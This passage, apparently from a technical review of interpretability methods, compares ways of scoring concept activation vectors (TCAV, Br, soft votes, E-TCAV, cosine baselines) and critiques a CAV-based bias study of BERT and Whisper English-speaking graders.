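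The fit is close because both scores depend in a similar way on $s$, the gap between a probe's average outputs for the two classes divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and the outputs follow a bell curve, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. At $s = 1$ the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92.

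The full covariance matrix is essential. When Ying and colleagues used only each activation's variance and ignored the correlations between activations, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.44 on the truthfulness data and from 0.94 to 0.002 on general language benchmarks. Standardising each activation separately, a common way to prepare data, is therefore a poor substitute. The relationship was also weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, for probes built from differences of means. The theory requires a reference probe close to the best linear classifier, and a difference of means is generally a worse classifier because it is a displacement.

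An $R^2$ of 0.98 is not evidence of sensitivity, because neither vector is the gradient of an output. The Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well a probe will read a concept from new data, but the model may not use what the probe reads. For example, in the truthfulness study by Ravfogel and others of the same group, pushing activations along a direction that identified true statements across all the domains slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one domain improved the answers.

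The same matrix can still help with a sensitivity score, by correcting the tilt of a classifier's CAV. Fisher's linear discriminant has the weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\bar a_+ - \bar a_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within each group, so multiplying by $\Sigma$ recovers the difference of means:

$$g^{\top}\Sigma\, w = g\cdot(\bar a_+ - \bar a_-)$$

In the example of false sensitivity, multiplying the classifier weights $(3, 1)$ by the noise variances, 0.5 and 1.5, gives $(1.5, 1.5)$. The dot product with the gradient $(1, -1)$ is then zero, as it should be. For other classifiers the correction is only approximate. An analyst who still has the probe set can get the same result more simply by subtracting the two means.

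## Combining many inputs into one score

Each photograph in a class has its own sensitivity score, but the analyst usually wants a single number for the class. The TCAV score counts the photographs with positive scores. The analyst could instead average the dot-product or cosine scores, or divide that average by the spread of the scores. These summaries can differ widely when a concept matters a lot for a few photographs and hardly at all for the rest.

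Suppose a class has 100 zebra photographs. The concept "grass" has a dot-product score of 8 for ten of them and −0.01 for the other ninety. The concept "stripes" scores 0.05 for half of each group and 0.15 for the other half.

| Summary | Grass, strong for ten | Stripes, weak for all |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive scores (TCAV score) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mean dot product | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Mean cosine, if every gradient has length 10 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
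| Mean cosine, if the ten gradients have length 80 and the rest length 1 | 0.001 | 0.090 |
| Mean dot product divided by its standard deviation | 0.33 | 2.0 |

The mean dot product favours grass, while the sign count and the last row favour stripes. The mean cosine depends on why the ten scores are large. If those ten gradients point more towards grass than the others do, grass keeps its advantage. If they are only longer, dividing by their length removes that advantage, as in the earlier three-photograph example.

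Strong effects in opposite directions can cancel, giving a neutral TCAV score or bringing the other summaries to zero. It's therefore worth plotting the individual scores, or at least reporting their standard deviation.

### What the sign count loses

If the ninety grass scores change from −0.01 to 0.01, the TCAV score rises from 0.10 to 1.00, while the mean dot product rises only from 0.79 to 0.81. Scores of 0.001 and 10 add equally to the count, while a score of −0.001 adds nothing. *LG-CAV* (2024) calls this sign-only measure "simpler but incomplete". One advantage of the count over the mean is that a single photograph with a huge gradient can't dominate it.

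The jump at zero also makes the count unstable. Using more random photographs steadily reduces the noise in the CAV and in each dot-product score, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. They attribute this to photographs whose scores are so close to zero that a slightly different CAV changes their sign.

Adding more zebra photographs may not help either, because every photograph's score uses the same CAV. Suppose 20 of the 100 photographs are borderline, each with an even chance of a positive score. If their signs varied independently, the TCAV score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If their gradients point the same way, the signs flip together and the standard deviation is 0.1, regardless of the number of photographs, as long as the same share is borderline.

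In theory, a photograph stops being borderline once the CAV is precise enough, unless its expected score is exactly zero. For photographs with scores near zero, this may take far more than 300 random photographs, the most that Wenkmann and Garreau used for each CAV in their main experiments. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the results. With 2,000 random photographs in total, the variance of the average was roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs.

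### Dividing the mean by its spread

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, proposed a summary that uses more than the sign. Their concepts are measurements, such as the average area of the cell nuclei in a picture of breast tissue. In place of a classifier, they fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations, and use its weights as the concept direction. These weights can tilt away from the concept for the same reason that a classifier's can. The bidirectional relevance score is

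$$\mathrm{Br} = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dot-product scores, and $R^2$ is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains. They then divide every concept's Br by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so the final scores lie between −1 and 1.

Br uses the sizes of the scores only relative to each other. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same. A tiny but consistent effect can therefore have a larger ratio than a large but variable one. If the scores are normally distributed, the ratio determines the TCAV score, because the share of positive scores is $\Phi(\hat\mu/\hat\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The ratio can still distinguish between concepts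 with TCAV scores near 1, since ratios of 3 and 6 both give a share above 0.99.

Graziani and colleagues tested the score on a network that classifies small patches of tissue as tumour or non-tumour, using 300 patches. Two of their concepts, contrast and correlation, describe the texture of the nuclei. Contrast measures how much brightness varies locally, and correlation measures how well one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's.

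| Concept | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0.1 | −1 |

The two measures agree on the direction of both effects. Correlation scores −1 because it had the largest absolute Br of the concepts tested, not because its effect is the strongest possible. Adding a stronger concept would shrink every other score toward zero, and even in a set of irrelevant concepts, one would score 1 or −1.

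A third concept, the Euler number, describes a shape by its pieces and holes. The regression predicted it poorly and unstably, so its direction was probably random. Over 30 repetitions, the TCAV score still differed from 0.5 with a p-value of 0.01, right at the chosen threshold, while Br did not differ from zero (p = 1.0). This favours Br, but the advantage may well come from $R^2$, which the analyst can also check separately. Because $R^2$ is multiplied into the score, a low Br could mean that the network ignores the concept or that the regression failed to find it. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes a later metric, Unit Ball Surface Sampling, introduced for mammograms to overcome shortcomings of both Br and the TCAV score.

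### A soft vote

Schnoor and colleagues keep the idea of counting but remove the jump. In the ordinary TCAV score, each photograph casts a vote of 1 if its dot-product score $S$ is positive and 0 otherwise. α-TCAV replaces this with a vote that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$s_\alpha(S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha S}}$$

The class's score is the average vote. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero:

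| Dot-product score | Hard vote | Soft vote, α = 1 | Soft vote, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every soft vote approaches 0.5. As $\alpha$ grows, the soft vote approaches the hard one, except that a score of exactly zero still gets 0.5.

The effect of a fixed $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the scores. In ResNet-50, Schnoor and colleagues found typical scores of about 0.001 in one layer and 0.01 in a later one, so with $\alpha = 1$ nearly every vote would be about 0.5 in both. They therefore divide the scores by their root mean square over the class and suggest an $\alpha$ between 1 and 3 for the rescaled scores.

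In the zebra example with $\alpha = 3$, this division raises the result for stripes from 0.57 to 0.89, but the result for grass only from 0.54 to 0.55. Changing the ninety grass scores from −0.01 to 0.01 now moves the normalised result by less than 0.01, so the jump is gone. But stripes get a much higher result than grass even though their mean effect is about an eighth as large, because the division removes each concept's overall scale.

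The choice of normalisation also determines whether differences in gradient length between photographs affect the scores, as they do with the dot product but not with the cosine. Dividing every score by one number for the whole class keeps these differences. Dividing each score by the noise it inherits from the CAV, as described earlier, removes them and can reduce the score to a multiple of the cosine.

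Dividing by the noise also gives the vote a clear meaning. Suppose a photograph's score varies around a true value $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV, and suppose all values of $\mu$ were equally plausible beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, after a score of $S$ the probability that $\mu$ is positive is

$$P(\mu > 0 \mid S) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,S}{\sigma}\right)$$

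Setting $\alpha$ to about $1.6\sqrt{N}/\sigma$ makes the soft vote nearly equal to this probability. Schnoor and colleagues call the result a calibrated probability that the concept contributes to the prediction. It measures confidence in the sign of the effect, not its size. With enough examples, even a true sensitivity of 0.001 gets a vote near 1, so the soft votes give nearly the same total as the hard count.

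The calibration also depends on how the analyst estimates $\sigma$. In their ResNet-50 experiments, Schnoor and colleagues use the spread of scores across photographs, which mostly reflects differences between the photographs rather than noise in the CAV. With that estimate, $N$ cancels out of the vote, so more data don't increase the vote's confidence, and the vote no longer equals the probability in the formula.

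### One CAV or many

Schnoor and colleagues reject the advice to average several runs. They recommend estimating one CAV from all the examples and using soft votes, because splitting the examples into batches makes each CAV, and so each photograph's hard vote, noisier. If $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$, a CAV from all the examples gives a positive hard vote with probability $\Phi(2) \approx 0.98$. If the analyst splits the same examples into ten batches, the probability for each CAV falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.74$. Averaged TCAV scores therefore move towards 0.5 as the batches get smaller, and scores from studies with different batch sizes aren't comparable.

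To compare the variances fairly, they choose $\alpha$ so that the soft vote has the same mean as the average of the hard votes. For a neutral concept, with $\mu = 0$, and a soft vote shaped like the normal curve $\Phi$, the exact ratio of the two variances with $s$ batches is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the soft vote}}{\text{variance of the averaged hard votes}} = \frac{2s}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{s}$$

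This ratio is 0.67 for two batches and approaches 0.64 as the number of batches grows, so the soft vote reduces the variance by about a third, or the standard deviation by about a fifth. For the logistic curve, Schnoor and colleagues estimate a reduction of about half, but their approximate formula gives only 72% of the true variance when the curve is shallow.

They tested the methods on ResNet-50 with the concepts dotted, striped and zigzagged, using difference-of-means CAVs, 1,000 examples in total and 50 repetitions. The soft vote with the matching $\alpha$ had a lower variance than averaging for every concept and number of batches. With $\alpha = 1$ the variance was only 8 to 13% of that from averaging, but the scores moved towards 0.5, which can lower the variance by itself, since a score that is always 0.5 has zero variance. One soft-vote estimate took about 2 seconds, compared with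 11 seconds for an average over 50 batches.

In another experiment, the soft vote's variance fell with more data, but the hard vote's did not. The soft vote used all the available data, while the hard vote always used a CAV from 50 examples, so the hard vote's variance had to stay flat whether or not any photographs were borderline.

The two recommendations concern different summaries, so they conflict less than they seem to. Averaging over runs helps a hard count, and a single CAV is better for a soft vote. The choice hardly matters for the mean dot product when the CAV is a difference of means. The raw inner product is linear in the CAV, so averaging it over equal-sized batches gives exactly the same result as using all the examples at once. A significance test still needs repeated runs, because a single CAV doesn't show how much the score would vary.

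### The layer before a linear output

All these summaries simplify when only a linear layer separates the activations from the logits. The logit of class $k$ is then $w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector, and its gradient is $w_k$ for every photograph. For a unit-length CAV $v$,

$$S = w_k \cdot v, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{w_k \cdot v}{\|w_k\|}$$

At this layer, the dot product and the cosine are the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score from one CAV can only be 0 or 1. Cosines of 0.01 and 0.6 both give a TCAV score of 1, so it's better to report the dot product or the cosine itself.

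Here, a TCAV score of 0.7 averaged over 30 CAVs means that 21 of the CAVs made an acute angle with the class weights, so the score reflects uncertainty about the CAV, not differences between zebras. If all 30 agree, the scores have no spread and the usual t-test fails. Br also fails, because $\hat\sigma$ is zero.

These results hold for logits. For a network with one logit and a sigmoid, such as the tumour classifier, the probability's gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$. Its direction is fixed but its length varies, so each concept's scores are the same values of $p(1-p)$ multiplied by a constant that depends on the concept. The ratio $\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$ is the same for every concept except for its sign, so Br ranks the concepts' strengths by $R^2$ alone. With more than two classes, the direction of the probability's gradient also depends on which other classes are likely, as in the tiger and horse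 example, so the TCAV score need not be 0 or 1. The same is true of the log-odds and of the loss that the official code differentiates.

### E-TCAV

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, save time by computing the TCAV score just before the linear output, where the gradient is constant and each CAV needs only one dot product. They use this score to estimate the score at earlier layers. They recommend this for the last five layers of a network, with a difference of means as the CAV.

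The estimate is useful only if the two layers' TCAV scores agree. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as one minus the absolute difference between the scores, averaged over concepts. Agreement of 1 is perfect, but 0.5 doesn't show that the layers agree, because a neutral score of 0.5 at the earlier layer always produces that value when the estimate is 0 or 1.

They tested 28 concepts in 50 combinations of class and concept, using three image networks and one text network. The datasets covered faces (CelebA), skin lesions (ISIC), synthetic shapes (SCDB), everyday images (ImageNet) and toxic comments. For ResNet-50, the agreement was:

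| Layers back | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

In ResNet-50, only average pooling and the linear layer come after the last block, and both are linear, so the gradient is already constant at that block's output. With the same probe set, a difference of means must give the same sign before and after pooling, so the first row is not evidence that the method works. The 0.955 presumably comes from different random draws.

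In earlier layers, the results are mixed. Across three image networks and four datasets, agreement exceeded 0.75 in 38 of 48 cases within four layers. But it was only 0.200 on CelebA for the last layer of DenseNet-121's final block, where a normalisation step and a ReLU come before the pooling. Agreement fell to 0.244 on ImageNet, which means that the estimate and the earlier layer usually pointed in opposite directions. For the text network, agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with a difference of means and between 0.44 and 0.70 with a support vector machine.

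Aslam and colleagues suggest using a support vector machine for ImageNet because its results are more consistent across layers. That is a weak reason to prefer it, since results can be consistent and still wrong. The ImageNet test also used only one concept, stripes, on a few animal classes.

E-TCAV saved 12.5 to 31.9% of the running time on CelebA. Ordinary TCAV estimates the CAV and then runs every photograph in the class forwards and backwards through part of the network. E-TCAV skips the second step but still has to process the probe set and estimate the CAV, which limits the saving when the class has few photographs. The saving grows with the number of photographs and the size of the network, and it accumulates when a training procedure recalculates concept scores for every batch.

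## Comparing layers and models

E-TCAV compares layers by their TCAV scores, which depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. Comparing how strongly a concept affects the output across layers or models also requires the size of the sensitivity. Dot products are hard to compare across layers because the gradient's length depends on the scale of each layer's activations. The cosine removes that length, so this comparison looks like its most useful application.

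Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) use the cosine this way in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*. They test whether the grades that two systems give for spoken English as a second language depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as a speaker's first language, gender or age.

### Two graders of spoken English

The main data come from BULATS, a business English test that trained examiners mark from 0 to 6. Candidates answer six short questions about themselves, their work or their plans. The data are split into 1,657 speakers for training, 188 for development and 465 for evaluation. They include each speaker's first language and, for most speakers, age and gender.

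One grader uses BERT and reads only a speech recogniser's transcript. The other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also has access to the recording. Their scores correlate with the examiners' marks at 0.76 and 0.79 respectively. Both graders condense a candidate's answers into one vector, then pass it through a few small layers to get a score. Labroo and colleagues analysed two points in this last stage of each grader. The BERT grader has 600 activations at the first point and 20 at the second, and the Whisper grader has 2,048 and 64.

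Each CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates, for example, Dutch speakers from everyone else. Proficiency concepts, such as "at least A2" (a mark of 2 or more), serve as a check on the method because the graders ought to respond to them.

The sensitivity measure is the mean cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine between the CAV and the gradient of the predicted score, averaged over speakers. For each speaker, the distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are orthogonal, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the mean distance from 1 gives the mean cosine score.

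Labroo and colleagues scale each CAV to the average length of the layer's activations before computing the cosine, to make CAVs comparable across layers and models. The scaling does not change the cosine, because the cosine divides by the CAV's length. In a dot product, the scaling would cancel the effect of multiplying every activation in a layer by the same number.

The approach goes back to *Analysing Bias in Spoken Language Assessment Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2021), which applied CAVs to an earlier grader that used hand-designed features. Collecting expert marks to check for every possible bias is impractical, so Wei, Gales and Knill used CAVs on the training data to decide which biases to check. They tested a standard grader and one with a deliberately added bias, and a strong bias found by the CAVs matched the bias in expert-marked test data. Labroo and colleagues credit them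 with adapting CAVs to a numerical score and comparing the concept direction with the gradient, but don't attribute the cosine distance to them. The 2021 result therefore supports the general approach but not the cosine specifically.

The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy and the mean cosine for each concept. Balanced accuracy averages the classifier's accuracy on speakers with the concept and its accuracy on speakers without it, so guessing gives 50%.

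| Concept | BERT, 600 activations | BERT, 20 | Whisper, 2,048 | Whisper, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least A2 | 88%, 0.19 | 87%, 0.54 | 92%, 0.17 | 89%, 0.11 |
| At least B1 | 84%, 0.17 | 84%, 0.37 | 86%, 0.08 | 82%, 0.12 |
| At least B2 | 80%, 0.11 | 80%, 0.24 | 82%, 0.07 | 79%, 0.11 |
| Female | 57%, 0.01 | 52%, −0.11 | 85%, −0.02 | 62%, −0.04 |
| Aged 30 or under | 60%, −0.02 | 54%, −0.06 | 75%, −0.01 | 59%, −0.02 |
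| Dutch | 66%, 0.09 | 66%, 0.48 | 89%, 0.04 | 71%, 0.11 |
| Gujarati | 59%, −0.03 | 66%, −0.10 | 89%, 0.00 | 71%, −0.04 |

The classifiers could detect every concept, including all eight first languages tested, only in Whisper's larger layer. At each of the other three points, they failed on more than half of the languages, usually by giving nearly every speaker the same label. Yet Whisper's cosines for gender, age and first language stay near zero. Labroo and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes far more about speakers than BERT does but hardly uses that information. They also conclude that BERT becomes more sensitive to proficiency closer to its output.

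The first half of the conclusion about Whisper is plausible, since a recording contains pitch and accent and a transcript doesn't. But the classifiers were tested on the same speakers they were trained on. With 2,048 activations for 1,657 speakers, they may have partly fit chance patterns. A penalty on the classifier's weights limits this, but only a test on held-out speakers would show how much of the 89% accuracy for Dutch holds for new speakers.

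The cosine of 0.11 for Dutch at Whisper's smaller layer doesn't show that the grader's scores are independent of whether a speaker is Dutch. The cosine for "at least A2" at that layer is also 0.11, and the scores must depend on proficiency because they follow the examiners' so closely.

### How large a cosine chance produces

The four layers have very different numbers of activations, and random directions have larger cosines in smaller layers. The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let $\hat g$ be a fixed vector of length one in $d$ dimensions, and let $u$ be a vector of length one that points in a uniformly random direction. Their cosine is $u \cdot \hat g$. Rotating the axes so that $\hat g$ lies along the first one doesn't change the distribution of $u$, so the cosine has the same distribution as $u_1$, the first entry of $u$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the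 average is zero. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the cosine} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

Averaging over speakers can reduce this standard deviation but never increase it. Every speaker's cosine uses the same direction $u$, so the mean cosine is $u \cdot m$, where $m$ is the average of the speakers' gradients, each scaled to length one. The standard deviation is then $\|m\|/\sqrt d$, and $\|m\|$ is at most 1, which it reaches when all the gradients point the same way.

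Labroo and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. The next table is our own calculation, which divides their mean cosines by $1/\sqrt d$:

| | BERT, 600 activations | BERT, 20 | Whisper, 2,048 | Whisper, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a random cosine | 0.041 | 0.224 | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| At least A2 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| At least B1 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| At least B2 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
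| Female | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Dutch | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gujarati | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Measuring cosines in units of the baseline changes the comparison between layers a lot. From BERT's first layer to its second, the cosine for "at least A2" rises from 0.19 to 0.54, but in units of the baseline it falls from 4.7 to 2.4. For Dutch, the cosine is 0.09 in the first layer and 0.48 in the second, but in either layer a random direction would give a cosine at least that far from zero about 3% of the time. Labroo and colleagues mention a very slight sensitivity against female speakers in BERT's second layer, where the cosine is −0.11. That is half a standard deviation from zero, and the classifier behind it was right only 52% of the time, so there is no reason to think the effect is real.

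The comparison between the models also changes. By the raw cosine, Whisper is less sensitive to proficiency than BERT, but its larger layer has the highest value in the table, 7.7. Whisper's smaller layer has no value above 1, even for proficiency, so a cosine near zero there is weak evidence that the grader ignores a concept.

The same pattern appears in a second dataset, the Speak & Improve corpus, which has 3,068 training speakers but no demographic records, so Labroo and colleagues inferred gender from the voice. BERT's cosine for "at least B1" rises from 0.23 to 0.77 between the two layers, but falls from 5.6 to 3.4 in baseline units. Whisper's cosine at the larger layer is 0.23, the same as BERT's at the first layer and more than ten times the baseline, although the researchers describe Whisper as staying close to the insensitive value on this dataset too.

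These results don't prove that BERT becomes less sensitive with depth. The units measure how surprising a cosine is, and the second layer's 0.54 is still a much larger share of the maximum rate than the first layer's 0.19. But that maximum is easier to approach in a small layer. BERT's second layer uses only 20 combinations of the 600 activations in the first. Any part of the first layer's CAV outside those combinations can't affect the score, but it lengthens the CAV and so reduces the cosine. The second layer no longer contains this unused part.

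### Shuffled labels

The uniform baseline is crude because CAVs don't point in uniformly random directions, even when the concept is meaningless. A CAV fitted to random groups of speakers will mostly point along directions in which the activations vary, and there may be few of these. In the earlier example, a language model had 8,192 activations per layer, but its data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. The baseline $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions and 0.1 for 100, so counting every activation can make it much too low. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which studies 1,036 concept directions in language models, uses the participation ratio to estimate how many dimensions are effectively in use and reports values in the hundreds at the middle layers.

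For a difference of means, there is a simple approximation. If the labels are random, the CAV is a random vector whose covariance is proportional to $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations. The standard deviation of its cosine with a gradient $g$ is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{g^{\top}\Sigma\, g}{\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}$$

This is the square root of the share of the total variance that lies along the gradient. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the share is $1/d$ and the formula gives $1/\sqrt d$ again. But a grader's scores probably depend on directions in which speakers differ a lot. If the variance along the gradient in BERT's first layer were ten times the average, the baseline would be 0.13 instead of 0.04, and the value for "at least A2" would fall from 4.7 to 1.5.

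Measuring the baseline is better than assuming it. The analyst shuffles the concept labels among the speakers, keeping the number of positive labels the same, fits a new CAV with the same method and computes its mean cosine. Repeating this a thousand times gives the cosines that this layer, classifier and group size produce for meaningless concepts. The analyst can then report the real cosine with the share of shuffled ones that are at least as large. For photographs, the random sets in TCAV's original significance test serve the same purpose.

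Simple shuffling can mislead when the groups differ in proficiency. Dutch speakers in BULATS score 0.82 higher on average than the other speakers, so a Dutch CAV partly points towards better English. Shuffled groups have no such gap, so the Dutch cosine could easily pass the test even if the grader is unbiased. Shuffling the labels only among speakers with similar marks fixes this, because the shuffled groups then have nearly the same gap as the real ones.

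Yeche, Harrison and Berthier (2019) introduced the Unit Ball Surface Sampling metric in *UBS*, also to make scores comparable across layers. They studied how radiomic features, numerical measurements of texture and shape in medical scans, affect a network's predictions. They used regression to find a direction for each feature, as Graziani and colleagues did for cell nuclei. They argued that existing scores adapt poorly to layers with many dimensions, and their metric is meant to scale better. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) gives its full name as Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling, which suggests a comparison with directions drawn uniformly from the surface of a ball. If so, UBS makes the same kind of correction as $1/\sqrt d$ and has the same weakness when activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

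### The layer before the score

The smaller layer of each grader feeds directly into a linear output, so the gradient is the same for every speaker, and a mean over 1,657 speakers is really a single cosine. At such a layer, the raw inner product of the gradient with a difference of means has a very simple meaning. If the predicted score is $w \cdot a + b$, then

$$w \cdot (\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}) = (w \cdot \bar a_{+} + b) - (w \cdot \bar a_{-} + b)$$

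which is the average predicted score of the Dutch speakers minus the average for everyone else. A grader that reproduced the examiners' marks perfectly would get 0.82 for Dutch, −0.45 for Gujarati and 0.00 for gender, without being biased relative to the examiners. Labroo and colleagues do compare their cosines with these gaps and conclude that BERT's first-language directions reflect the imbalance in the data. Their CAVs are classifier weights, so the identity doesn't apply to them exactly, but it shows why a large cosine for Dutch is to be expected here.

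It also offers a more direct test, which is the difference between the predicted gap and the examiners' gap. This difference is in marks and doesn't depend on the layer's size or units, so it can be used to compare BERT and Whisper without any CAV. An internal analysis is then mainly useful for finding where in the network a difference arises.

### CAVs from a sparse autoencoder

A linear classifier can miss a concept or mix it with others if the layer represents many things in overlapping directions. Labroo and colleagues therefore also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation vector. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer latent vector and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, setting the rest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. For BERT, the activation has 20 entries and the latent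 vector has 80, of which at most 16 are nonzero. For Whisper, the activation has 2,048 entries and the latent vector has 6,144, of which at most 480 are nonzero.

The concept classifiers were trained on the latent vectors, and the decoder then converted their weights into directions in the original layer. The concepts became easier to read, and no classifier failed completely any longer. This is expected because the latent vectors have three or four times as many entries, which makes any two groups easier to separate.

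The cosines mostly moved towards zero. In BERT's second layer, Dutch fell from 0.48 to 0.08 and "at least A2" from 0.54 to 0.33, while at Whisper's larger layer Dutch stayed at 0.04. Some cosines rose, such as "at least B2" in BERT's second layer, which went from 0.24 to 0.32. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder doesn't improve the measurement of bias, because training it to rebuild activations doesn't reward preserving a concept direction's alignment with the gradient. They suggest training future autoencoders to preserve the score as well.

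The way they map the CAVs back may contribute to the loss. A decoder converts a displacement in the latent space into a displacement in the activations. Classifier weights are rates of change, so passing them through the decoder wrongly treats them as displacements. A difference of means in the latent space would pass through correctly, but the result would be the difference between the two groups' average rebuilt activations. If the autoencoder rebuilds activations well, this is almost the same vector as the difference of means taken directly on the activations, so the autoencoder would add little.

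### One concept in two layers

Even with a perfect baseline for every layer, scores may not be comparable across layers, because a CAV for stripes in one layer may affect the network differently from one in the next.

The chain rule shows what it would take. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activation into the later one's, and let $J$ be the matrix of its derivatives at one input. A small step $v$ in the earlier layer becomes a step $Jv$ in the later layer. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients in the two layers, then $g_1 = J^{\top}g_2$, and so

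$$g_1 \cdot v = g_2 \cdot (Jv)$$

If the analyst carries the step forward through the network, the raw inner product is the same in both layers, but the cosine usually changes because the layers scale their activations differently. In the earlier example, the cosine was 0.0995 at the input and 0.995 at the hidden layer. The cosine can therefore rise or fall across layers even when the concept's effect on the output does not change.

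In practice, analysts estimate a new CAV at each layer instead of carrying one forward. Nicolson and colleagues ask whether two such CAVs can ever be equivalent. They call $v_1$ and $v_2$ consistent if adding $v_1$ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding $v_2$ in the later one:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a$$

They prove that, for a smooth $f$, this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a function that repeats itself every time the activation moves by $v_1$. The main step is short. Choose a matrix $M$ with $Mv_1 = v_2$, and let $p(a) = f(a) - Ma$ be what remains of $f$. Then

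$$p(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - Mv_1 = p(a)$$

so $p$ repeats with period $v_1$. A network could in principle learn such a function, but it would be a strange coincidence if the period matched a CAV.

A single ReLU shows how ordinary layers fail the condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no single step after the ReLU reproduces both results.

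The definition may be too strict, since a comparison between layers needs only rough agreement on realistic inputs, so Nicolson and colleagues also measured the mismatch, using stripes near the end of a ResNet-50 image network. They added a small multiple of the earlier layer's CAV to the activation, ran the result through to the next layer, and measured its distance from the activation they got by adding the later layer's CAV there directly. The distance was smaller for real stripe CAVs than for random directions or CAVs from random photographs, so the two CAVs have something in common. But it was larger than for a vector they had optimised to match, and even that vector didn't bring the distance to zero. They suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

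Conclusions about a concept's influence can reverse from one layer to another. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset of simple shapes, called Elements, so that they knew which concepts define each class. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for crosses indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the classifiers could identify shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes, even though the accuracy for stripes was above 96% in all of these layers.

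To find out how common this is, they scored each pair of concept and class by how well its significant TCAV scores agree on the direction of the effect. The score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if they split evenly:

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Even split between layers | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| At least a quarter of layers disagree with the rest | 23% | 14% |

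Most results don't depend on the layer, but roughly one in five or one in seven does to a worrying extent. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, which reveals disagreements between layers but doesn't show which one to trust. Since the test counts only directions, comparisons of size are probably even less reliable.

Language models are a partial exception. Their layers all add to the same residual stream, so CAVs from different layers can be compared directly. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a mathematical concept's vectors in adjacent layers. Vectors built from 90 randomly chosen texts gave the same figures, so the similarity comes from the residual stream and not from the concept. This is why a baseline should come from the data. In a stream with thousands of dimensions,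 a baseline of $1/\sqrt d$ would have made 0.88 look like strong evidence that the concept persists across layers.

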